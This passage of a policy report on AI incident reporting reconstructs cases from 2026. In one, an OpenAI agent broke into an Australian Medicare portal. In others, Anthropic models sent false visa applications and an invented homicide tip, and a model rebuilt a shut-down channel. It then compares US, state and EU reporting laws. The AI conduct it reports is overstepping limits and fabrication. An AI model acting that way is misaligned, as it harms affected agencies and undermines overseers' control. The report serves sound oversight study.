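The effect of a safe harbour is harder to predict. OpenAI faces investigations by Bonta and the FTC, and a lawsuit from a legal nonprofit that alleges the breach violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A safe harbour that only waived fines for late reports would not protect a company from such investigations or lawsuits. Broader protection might have persuaded OpenAI to disclose the wiki takeover sooner, but it could also weaken the claims of companies that the agents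 harmed.

Checking repairs could also have been useful. Küsters reports that OpenAI shut down a channel the agents were using to share information, and that a model still running rebuilt it within two days. A regulator that followed up might have asked for proof that the repair had worked, which would have required at least one more document from the company.

GovAI's seventh recommendation is to share lessons among developers, but none of the seven is for governments to share reports with one another. Even if all seven had been in force, California's emergency office might still have had to learn from the press what OpenAI had told Brussels.

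## Late and informal notices: the Australian Medicare breach and Anthropic's test incidents

In 2026, AI agents under test also got into government systems and sent false information to government offices. The governments affected had no reporting channel for AI incidents, so the developers chose when and how to tell them. OpenAI told Australia 83 days after an agent broke into a health statistics website. Anthropic told the US State Department about a false visa application four or five months after a model sent it. In each case, most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident.

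### How the news reached Canberra

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI had given an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data. The events ran as follows, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

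- 19 June, between about 04:00 and 05:00: The agent entered the portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
- 10 September, 02:42: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 14:12: Agency staff found the email during a daily check of that inbox.
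- 15 September: They confirmed that the security flaw was real.
- About 19 September: The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute.
- By 24 September: The government had told the public, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

In San Francisco time, the agent entered the portal on 18 June and OpenAI sent its email on 9 September. In Australia, each event fell a day later. Unless the forms specify a time zone, a Californian form and an Australian one could give different dates for both events and each be correct.

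In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September for both the access and its response. Fischer and Presta report that it had waited to finish its internal investigation, and that it conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. One reason to wait is that a company still searching billions of runs may have to correct an early report several times. But the flaw in the portal stayed open in the meantime, and a short warning in August would have let Services Australia start repairs about four weeks earlier, whatever the investigation found.

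OpenAI had some grounds for choosing this address, since Services Australia set up the inbox for outsiders who find security flaws, and OpenAI was reporting one. The email also said that an OpenAI model had used the flaw, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. However, the agency's staff handled it like any other tip. On 14 September, its head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", which could describe either a harmless coding error or a break-in by an outside company's AI agent.

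The government called the disclosure "inadequate", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor for personal privacy because the agent did not appear to have obtained anyone's personal details. Officials were also slow, taking a day and a half to open the email and nine days to tell the people who coordinate national cyber security, although nobody outside the agency could have known that the email was waiting.

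The breach also involved more than one agency. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reported that OpenAI had named four Australian agencies whose websites its models had accessed in June. Australia had no national contact point for such incidents, so a developer in OpenAI's position had to find the right person at each agency.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

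Anthropic's incidents involved public web forms. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer. It sent 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The department had processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems.

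In a separate test, a model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. The tip was dated 18 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged it as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and notified the police in early October.

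The company described both cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others involving federal, state and local government websites. It judged that they had done minimal harm. It had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House, which responded by telling all AI developers that prompt disclosure was "not optional".

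The State Department and the Philadelphia police had evidence of these incidents in their files for weeks or months. Neither could have been expected to recognise it, because such offices routinely receive incomplete visa applications and worthless tips. Only Anthropic had the logs that connected the application and the tip to a test.

### The three intervals

The time between an incident and public knowledge of it has three parts: the time until the developer detects the incident, the time from then until the affected government is notified, and the time from notification to publication. These intervals are approximate for Anthropic's incidents because the company's discovery dates are known only as "late September".

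| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | About 2 weeks |
| Visa application sent in May | About 4 to 5 months | About 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Visa applications sent in August | About 3 to 9 weeks | About 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | About 10 weeks | About 1 to 2 weeks | About a week or less |

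Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The table separates the two delays. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip and then perhaps a week or two to report it. Even if it had reported the tip within an hour of noticing it, it would still have been about ten weeks late by the police's measure. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach, then chose to wait another 29 days before reporting it.

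The last interval has a different trade-off, because early publication warns other organisations that might have the same problem but can also reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly for this reason and partly because they asked it not to. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. An arrangement that sends one report to many authorities would need a rule about who may publish and when, since any recipient could otherwise publish without the others' agreement.

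While an outside laboratory was testing it, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies. Nobody required Google to make this public. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months and told the public only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Outside testing also complicates the first interval. Under the EU's Code of Practice and the US state laws, the deadline depends on what the developer knows. If a laboratory notices a breach and spends three weeks checking it before telling the developer, the developer's deadline does not start during those weeks. A developer could shorten this delay by contractually requiring its testers to pass on any suspected breach within a day.

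### What a shorter deadline could have changed

Suppose that Australia had already had a reporting law in June, and that its deadline ran from discovery, as deadlines in the EU and US states broadly do. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and reported on the last permitted day, the government would have heard:

| Deadline | Latest date of notice | Days after the breach | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
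| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 | – |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 69 | 14 |
| 5 days, as in the EU's Code for cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 59 | 24 |
| 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois | 15 August | 57 | 26 |
| Immediate | 12 August | 54 | 29 |

Any of these would have helped, because the flaw was open throughout. But New York's deadline would bring the report only 12 days sooner than California's, and no deadline of this type would shorten the first 54 days. Designs that let a developer report once can reduce its paperwork after it has found an incident, and perhaps get the news out a little sooner, but they also don't help it find one.

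A company can miss incidents even when it is looking for them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems without permission. The search had missed a batch of records, which the company came across in August while assembling material for METR. In that batch it found a fourth incident, which dated from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, used an automated first pass to select 9.2 million of them for closer review by a model, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

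That last phrase leaves room for less severe cases, and a month later Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip. The company considers these far milder than the four break-ins, which is reasonable from a security standpoint. A police force could rank them differently, because an investigator might have wasted a week looking for an invented witness. A developer that searches only for incidents it considers serious will tend to miss some that matter to a particular agency.

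The companies' own remedies address detection more directly than any reporting law. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff can now stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring works. The inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such experts could shorten the first two intervals if they could see the logs and report without the company's permission.

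Legislators could also start the deadline on the day a competent developer should have noticed the incident, which would remove the advantage of not looking. That day would be hard to prove. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs to find the Medicare breach, and a court would have to decide how much of that searching OpenAI could reasonably have been required to do in June.

### Why a report to the home regulator may go no further

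OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so a natural way to report once would be for them to report to a regulator there, which would then inform other governments. These incidents suggest that passing the report on to other governments needs as much attention as the companies' initial report.

If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California in August, state law would not have required officials to tell Australia, and the law's list of permitted recipients includes no foreign governments. From January, New York's new office could perhaps choose to tell a foreign government about such a report, but it will not have to. A report to the EU's AI Office would have had the same problem, since the AI Act provides for copies to authorities in EU member states.

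The same gap exists on a smaller scale within the United States because its government is federal. Anthropic told the White House and each affected agency separately. If it had told only the White House, Philadelphia's police would have depended on a federal official to recognise that a local force was involved and find the right person to call. In Australia, a message took nine days to get from one agency's inbox to the Prime Minister's office, even though both were part of the same government and it had good reason to hurry.

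In November, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that no government had received a report of such an incident before the Medicare case, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). But OpenAI had told the European Commission about the Hugging Face breach in July. Marles may have meant break-ins to a government's own systems, which would make his remark easier to defend. If he meant breaches by AI agents in general, he apparently did not know that the Commission had been handling another one for months.

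A workable scheme would have to separate reports to regulators from notices to the organisation whose system the agent entered. Regulators need a report to understand what happened and judge the company, while the affected organisation needs a notice so that it can fix the flaw. Governments can merge the reports without losing much, but the affected organisation needs its notice directly and at once, even if it is a government agency. The notice can be short, since Services Australia could have started work with the name of the portal, the nature of the flaw and a telephone number.

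The developer will usually know whom to notify. OpenAI could identify the portal from its logs, and Anthropic could identify the police form from its own. If the developer knows only that an agent reached an unfamiliar server, a regulator with good contacts abroad may be better able to trace the owner, and forwarding would then be more useful than a direct notice.

### Requests, promises and Australia's planned law

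Other governments have asked for faster notice, though they do not yet have laws requiring it. At a closed-door meeting during a cybersecurity conference in Singapore in October, countries pressed Anthropic and OpenAI for more transparency and faster reporting, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026). Their request concerned AI systems used in cyberattacks and breaches, so it would cover the Medicare portal breach but probably not a false tip typed into a public form.

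OpenAI had announced its own framework for faster reporting in September. It also told Australians that it wanted to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. Such a framework can take effect long before a parliament passes a law, and it can apply in countries that never pass one. But the company still decides whether an incident qualifies and whether it met its own deadline. The framework would also do little to help an affected government if the notice still went to a general inbox.

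Australia has decided to legislate. On 10 November, Albanese released the 18 recommendations of a review that he had commissioned after the breach, and accepted all of them. He announced a regulator with the power to impose large fines. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in the country. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, and Bot Mutiny lists six duties that it is considering:

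- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from the model
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of the model
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes

"Rapidly" sets no deadline, and the recommendation behind it is only that the government "consider" compulsory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Another recommendation covers near misses and includes protections for companies that disclose them, modelled on Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. Together, these would reach much further than the US state laws and further than the EU's definition of a serious incident. On their face they would cover the Medicare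 breach, although Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether it would have broken the planned rules.

However, the review also asks officials to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that the people in charge should be criminally liable because these companies are too rich for fines to matter. He may be right about fines, but an executive who could be prosecuted over an incident has a strong reason to let lawyers edit the first report, and perhaps to delay it. Kwon has said that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting in Australia, but it might not if the reports could be used to prosecute its staff. The protection for disclosures would therefore have to be settled along with the offence.

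A broad Australian threshold would also limit how far Australia could rely on reports made elsewhere. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the US state laws. If Australia had agreed to accept Californian reports in place of its own, it could therefore have received no report of the Medicare breach.

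## Accepting a report made under another law: California's federal clause and US cyber rules

US law has two forms of recognition, in which one authority accepts a report made under another's law. California, New York and Illinois can accept reports that frontier developers make under a federal AI rule, although no federal rule yet clearly qualifies. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, will let operators of critical infrastructure skip a CIRCIA report if another federal agency is already due to receive much the same information.

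### How California's clause works

California's clause is in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. It works in five steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
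2. A developer that wants to rely on the federal document declares this to the office.
3. The developer reports under the federal document. California treats it as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the regulation. The office must revoke it if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

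California does not automatically receive a copy of the federal report. The office may designate a federal rule even if that rule requires no report to the state, and the clause itself does not require the developer to send one. State officials might therefore learn of an incident only if federal officials passed the report on. The office's annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it could omit an incident reported only to the federal government.

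The fourth step can make a developer worse off. Suppose the federal deadline is 24 hours and a developer reports after three days. The report would have been 12 days early under California's own rule, but the developer has broken state law because it chose the federal standard. Federal guidance is usually voluntary, but once California has designated a guidance document and a developer has declared that it will follow it, the state can treat a failure to follow it as a violation. Some developers may prefer to keep sending California its short report and avoid the risk.

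### The matching clauses in New York and Illinois

California does not appear to have designated anything so far. New York and Illinois have similar clauses, which are not yet in force. The table compares California's clause with those in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| Part of the clause | California | New York | Illinois |
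|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Compulsory, on the emergency agency's website |
| Reporting standards | Substantially equivalent or stricter | The same | The same |
| Purpose of the federal rule | To assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | The same | To do so in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act |
| Independent audits | No condition | No condition | The federal rule must require audits equivalent to Illinois's or stricter |
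| What the developer no longer has to do separately | Comply with the reporting section | Report incidents | Potentially, comply with the whole act |
| Copy to the state | Not required | Required, at the same time as the federal report | Not required |

Illinois's agency "shall" designate one or more federal rules, which would be impossible if none qualified. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* offers a more workable reading, that the agency must designate any federal rules that meet the conditions. Under that reading, the agency has nothing to post if no rules qualify.

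All three clauses apply only to federal rules, so no state can use its clause to accept a report made to another state or to the EU's AI Office.

If a federal rule did qualify in all three states, it would reduce the number of filings only slightly. In the worked example of the hospital outages, the developer would replace its four state filings with one federal report and a copy for New York, reducing the total from 15 to 13. Better records could be the larger benefit. New York's rule on copies covers every incident report that the federal standard requires, so if that standard required updates, New York would get those too. Its file would then show 20,000 affected patients instead of 4,000, because the developer would have to send the correction.

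### The federal incident process

The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded in October that developers make immediate disclosures, but the White House has not yet finished designing a way for them to do so. The force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI.

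Stan reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's four leaders, is designing a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. The task force's demand therefore has political force but no deadline in hours, definition of an incident or stated fine.

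Developers also have reason to be careful about what they tell the task force. Another of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic the day before the meeting. A company that reported to one body could reasonably worry about how the other would use the report.

The administration seems to have recognised this problem. In mid-November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the AI software company Emergent. Michael was still working with developers on standard reporting protocols then. The advice resembles the safe harbours that GovAI recommends, but each agency decides how to apply it, and it does not bind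 state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

### The October guidance and its definition of a control incident

The most detailed federal text is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026). NIST is the federal standards institute, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. The last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

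NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures must set the limits of the task or protect human oversight, and they can be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agent's actions do not meet the definition, however much damage they do.

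The definition doesn't require harm, and Hoefer explains that an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. He sees the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted as a close fit. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal probably fit too, since nobody had told the agents to enter either system. The guidance also covers control near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. On paper, then, the federal agencies have invited reports of many events that California's law leaves out.

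But a wide definition can still have gaps. California's law covers four kinds of incident, and the federal definition captures only some versions of the first two:

| Incident reportable in California | Would it be a federal control incident? |
|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury | Only if an agent did it uninstructed. A human thief would not count |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Only if an agent acted uninstructed. Deliberate use of a model to build a weapon would not count |
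| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Probably yes, and injury is not necessary |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Usually yes, even without the increased risk |

The guidance is also aimed mainly at training and testing, though it may apply to companies that deploy agents. It has no equivalent of California's 15-day limit or its 24-hour limit for imminent danger. It is probably too incomplete for California to designate, even though it is broader than state law in some respects.

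### What a qualifying federal channel would need

A guidance document would be enough in principle, so the states would not have to wait for Congress. Michael's protocol could qualify in California if the administration published it with a deadline of 15 days or less, a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and a definition of an incident that covers misuse and stolen weights as well as uncontrolled agents. To qualify in New York, it would need a 72-hour deadline that can start from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

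Illinois's clause would be harder to satisfy because of its condition on audits. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that on 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord they had signed in September. The deadline for hiring outside safety auditors was the end of December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names the companies involved as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. But the accord is not binding, and Illinois's clause calls for a federal document that "requires" audits. Those audits must also cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and its incident reporting, so an audit that only checked whether a model was safe to release would not meet the condition.

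The federal government may also set a different computing threshold for frontier models than the states do. An executive order creating a voluntary federal regime for these models left the threshold to the director of the NSA, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If the NSA chose a threshold above the states' 10^26 operations, some developers would have state duties but no federal channel to use. The firm cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the states' threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a mismatch that affects few companies now could later affect many.

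A new federal law could provide the reporting channel instead, but it would need careful drafting. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing is broader than California's, so a developer relying on the federal law could stop reporting some incidents that California's rules cover.

More federal work is under way. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists areas for future work, including information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. The states would most need to see these parts of a reporting system before relying on it.

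### Replacing the state laws altogether

Congress could also reduce the number of reports by overriding the state laws, which is called pre-emption. Pre-emption would remove the state's reporting duty and its power to fine a developer that fails to report, whereas recognition leaves the state's law in place and changes how a developer may comply with it.

The Trump administration has favoured a national law over what Pozza, Scott and White call a fragmented patchwork of state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the President signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The order told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The commission probably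 lacks the power to do this without new legislation, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws or pass its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law a year later, he complained that Congress and the President had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Unless that changes within weeks, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect as planned.

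The effect of a federal law would depend on its design. In the worked example, the developer makes four filings under the state AI laws, and a federal law could change that number in any of these ways:

- Congress overrides the state laws and creates no duty of its own: no filings under US AI laws.
- Congress overrides them and requires a federal report: one filing.
- Congress sets a federal minimum, lets the states keep their laws, and the states do not designate it: five filings.
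- Congress sets the same minimum and all three states designate it: two filings, one of them the copy for New York.

The first design saves the most paperwork but would leave US authorities dependent on voluntary disclosure, and in 2026 they often heard about incidents late. The second is the simplest way to get one compulsory report in the United States, but it would depend entirely on one authority. If federal officials set a narrow threshold or ignored the reports, no state could ask for its own. The fourth design requires one additional email and lets the states still act, so it seems the better choice while nobody knows how well a federal office would work.

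No US law could affect the developer's four reports to the AI Office.

### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

The United States has been trying to solve the same problem in cybersecurity for longer. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, in 2022. It will require covered companies in sectors such as energy, health and finance to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA has estimated that the law could cover about 316,000 organisations.

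Many of those organisations already report to other agencies. CIRCIA required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a council to study the overlap, and in 2023 the department published an inventory of reporting duties in *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*. The inventory listed 45 duties in force across 22 federal agencies and seven more that agencies had proposed. The report recommended that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a model form wherever practicable. The recommendations are not binding, and some of the duties come from statutes that only Congress can change.

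CIRCIA's own answer is an exception for companies that must report to another federal agency anyway. It applies only if:

- a law, regulation or contract requires the company to report to that agency
- the report contains substantially similar information
- the deadline is substantially similar
- CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a working way to share reports

The last condition ensures that CISA still receives the information. CIRCIA requires any federal agency that receives a cyber-incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, so a company that uses the exception sends only one report. California's AI clause has no comparable requirement, so a report made to a federal agency might never reach the state.

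Existing duties show how hard the test could be to pass. Banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. That is fast enough, but the rule doesn't prescribe what the notice must contain and banks can give it by telephone, so the information would probably fall short. Listed companies give investors more detail, but their deadline starts only when they decide an incident is material, which can be long after they discover it. If CIRCIA covered the Peoria hospital in the worked example, the hospital's 60-day health-privacy report would arrive far too late to replace one to CISA.

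The agency could fix such a mismatch by changing its rule, or CISA could ask for less. Until then, an agreement between them would achieve little. CISA would also have to negotiate with each agency separately, which would mean around 20 agreements if every agency in the inventory wanted its reports to count. Each agreement would need revision whenever either side changed its form.

A company that uses the exception to report only to another agency may also lose some legal protection. CIRCIA limits how reports can be used in lawsuits and regulatory enforcement, but those limits are written for reports submitted directly to CISA. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise reporting to both agencies.

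The exception cannot be tested until a final rule takes effect, because companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA before then. The law has therefore not removed any duplicate reports, more than four years after Congress passed it. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for a final version and then set May 2026 as its target.

CIRCIA is unlikely to become the federal channel for California's clause. It is meant to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, which is at best an indirect way to detect catastrophic risk from AI. It also requires reports mainly from victims. If a frontier developer's agents broke into a power company, the power company would have to report to CISA, but the developer might not, because nobody had attacked its own systems. A state AI law requires the developer to report, so the power company's report and the developer's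 could not properly substitute for each other.

### Does recognition favour the weakest law?

One objection to recognition is that companies will choose the least demanding law they can find. Authorities that want to attract or keep those companies might then weaken their own rules to match, and over time the least demanding law would become the standard in practice.

The equivalence conditions in the state laws make this difficult, at least on paper. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline could qualify in California but not in New York or Illinois, so developers would still have to file there within 72 hours. To give developers a single report for all three states, federal officials would have to match the strictest deadline and the broadest trigger, and meet Illinois's condition on audits. The conditions therefore give anyone who wants a single report a reason to push for a stricter federal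 standard. Developers also have some say, because each can decline to use a federal rule it finds too demanding and keep reporting to the states.

The word "substantially" is a weaker part of the clause, because an official under pressure to simplify might accept a federal rule that covers everything in California's definition except deception of the developer. Developers using the federal rule would then not have to tell anyone about a model that deceived its monitors, and the state would lose the only category of incident that can warn it before anyone is hurt.

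A federal rule can also match California's on paper and be poorly enforced. If federal officials routinely accepted reports that were a week late and two sentences long, the text of the rule would still be as strict as California's. The state could sue a developer for missing the federal standard, but only if it knew about the late report, and neither California nor Illinois is entitled to a copy. New York's officials would receive the report on the same day as federal officials. They could check its date and contents, and revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualified. Sending a copy takes the developer almost no effort, so other states that want a federal clause would do well to use New York's version.

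CIRCIA instead guards against weak reports by making CISA a party to each agreement. If another agency's reports lacked detail, CISA would see that and could refuse to renew the agreement. This approach is slower, because no company benefits until the agencies finish negotiating.

### Why recognition is harder between countries

California's clause lets the state accept federal reports without requiring the federal government to accept California's or agree to anything. One state office makes that decision and can reverse it. Federal and state officials also work under the same constitution, and all three state laws allow officials to share reports with the federal government. Most importantly, California can still punish violations when it gives up its own report, because it can treat a failure to meet the federal standard as a breach of state law.

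Mutual recognition between countries requires each side to make the same judgement about the other. The EU and California would have to compare their reporting thresholds, when their deadlines start and what their reports must contain, then keep comparing them as the laws changed. The work grows quickly with more members. Five authorities that all accepted one another's reports would have to make 20 judgements, since each would assess four others. If they all accepted reports made to one common standard, only five judgements would be needed.

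EU and California law would not pass a strict equivalence test today, because each covers incidents the other leaves out. The EU's definition of a serious incident does not cover a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone, and the Code of Practice has no general 24-hour rule for imminent danger. California's reports, in turn, would omit most of the deaths and rights violations that the AI Act covers.

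Confidentiality is another difficulty, because a report can contain trade secrets or details of an unrepaired security flaw, and an authority that accepts it from abroad needs the full text. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately, but California's law has no comparable provision. A developer could avoid the problem by sending the report to both authorities itself, but it would then still be reporting twice.

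One-way recognition would be easier than a mutual arrangement because a state could adopt it without the EU's agreement. California's legislature could, for example, let developers use a report made under the EU's Code for incidents that cause death, provided they sent the state a copy and continued to report deception separately. New York and Illinois would need an extra rule on timing, because the Code's deadline is 10 days and theirs is 72 hours. Each state would also have to trust a foreign authority's definitions and would have no influence over later changes to them.

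No proposal for the EU and the United States to accept each other's AI incident reports appears to have been published. The closest precedent is in cybersecurity. In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security and the European Commission published a comparison of the department's 2023 recommendations with the EU's NIS2 Directive, covering definitions, deadlines and the contents of reports. It was meant to bring the two systems closer together, but it did not suggest that either side accept the other's reports. A similar comparison for AI would first need a US federal reporting standard for the Commission to compare with its own.

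## The EU's single entry point: one portal for many laws

Unlike recognition, a single submission hub does not require comparing laws, because each authority keeps its own law and still receives a report. The European Commission proposed such a hub in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. The plan does not cover the AI Act. In October 2026, the member states backed national portals instead of the hub.

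### The laws it would cover

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend several laws to create what the Commission calls the single entry point. According to Taylor Wessing, companies would use it for reports under:

- NIS2, for significant network-security incidents
- the GDPR, for breaches of personal data
- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for major IT incidents at banks and other financial firms
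- the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, for incidents that threaten essential services
- the eIDAS Regulation, for incidents at companies that provide services such as electronic signatures

The Commission also plans to add rules for electricity and aviation.

The portal would build on one that ENISA is already developing under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which covers the security of software and connected products. A severe incident reported under the CRA would also count as reported under NIS2, provided the report contained the information NIS2 requires. A NIS2 report would not replace a CRA report. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asks in *Digital omnibus* (2026) for recognition to work in both directions.

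### How a report would reach the authorities

The Commission's proposal leaves much of the technical design to ENISA. In February 2026 the agency presented possible solutions to more than 150 national officials, and the Commission summarised them in slides published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). On that basis, a company would probably report like this:

1. The company works out which laws apply to the incident. The portal does not decide this.
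2. It logs in, perhaps with a digital identity wallet.
3. It enters what the earliest deadline requires, such as a NIS2 early warning.
4. The portal passes the relevant information to each authority entitled to it. ENISA might check the report's format, but it would act only as a technical service provider, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.
5. The authorities open the report in their own systems. They can assign a case number, contact the company directly and offer help.
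6. The company later retrieves its report and adds the information that the next deadline requires.

If the portal is out of service, the company reports through another channel.

ENISA would have 18 months after the regulation entered into force to build the portal, and would have to run a pilot for each law. The Commission would then assess whether the portal was reliable and kept reports confidential. Companies would have to start using the portal at 18 months, so the pilots and the assessment would have to be finished by then too. If the portal failed the assessment, the start could move to 24 months after the regulation entered into force.

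### What the proposal harmonises

The proposal would mainly change where companies send reports. Alston & Bird, summarising a European Parliament briefing from March 2026, explain that existing deadlines and substantive requirements would stay the same. The main exception is the GDPR. Companies would have 96 hours to notify a data protection authority, up from 72, and would have to do so only if a breach was likely to cause a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, whereas any likely risk is enough now. Neither change would take effect until the portal was working.

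The higher threshold would mean one less report for many companies, but it could make the authorities' records differ more. For example, a short network failure at a clinic that exposed a few appointment times might be significant under NIS2. If it posed no high risk to patients, the clinic would report it to the cybersecurity authority but not to the data protection authority.

The extra day is of limited use because the other laws keep shorter deadlines. NIS2 still requires a warning within 24 hours. Financial firms covered by DORA must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In the worked example, the Leipzig hospital's deadline for notifying Saxony's data protection commissioner would move from 11:00 on 4 March to 11:00 on 5 March. But the hospital would still have to send the federal cybersecurity office (BSI)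 a detailed notification by 05:00 on 4 March, so its staff would need to establish most of the same facts by then.

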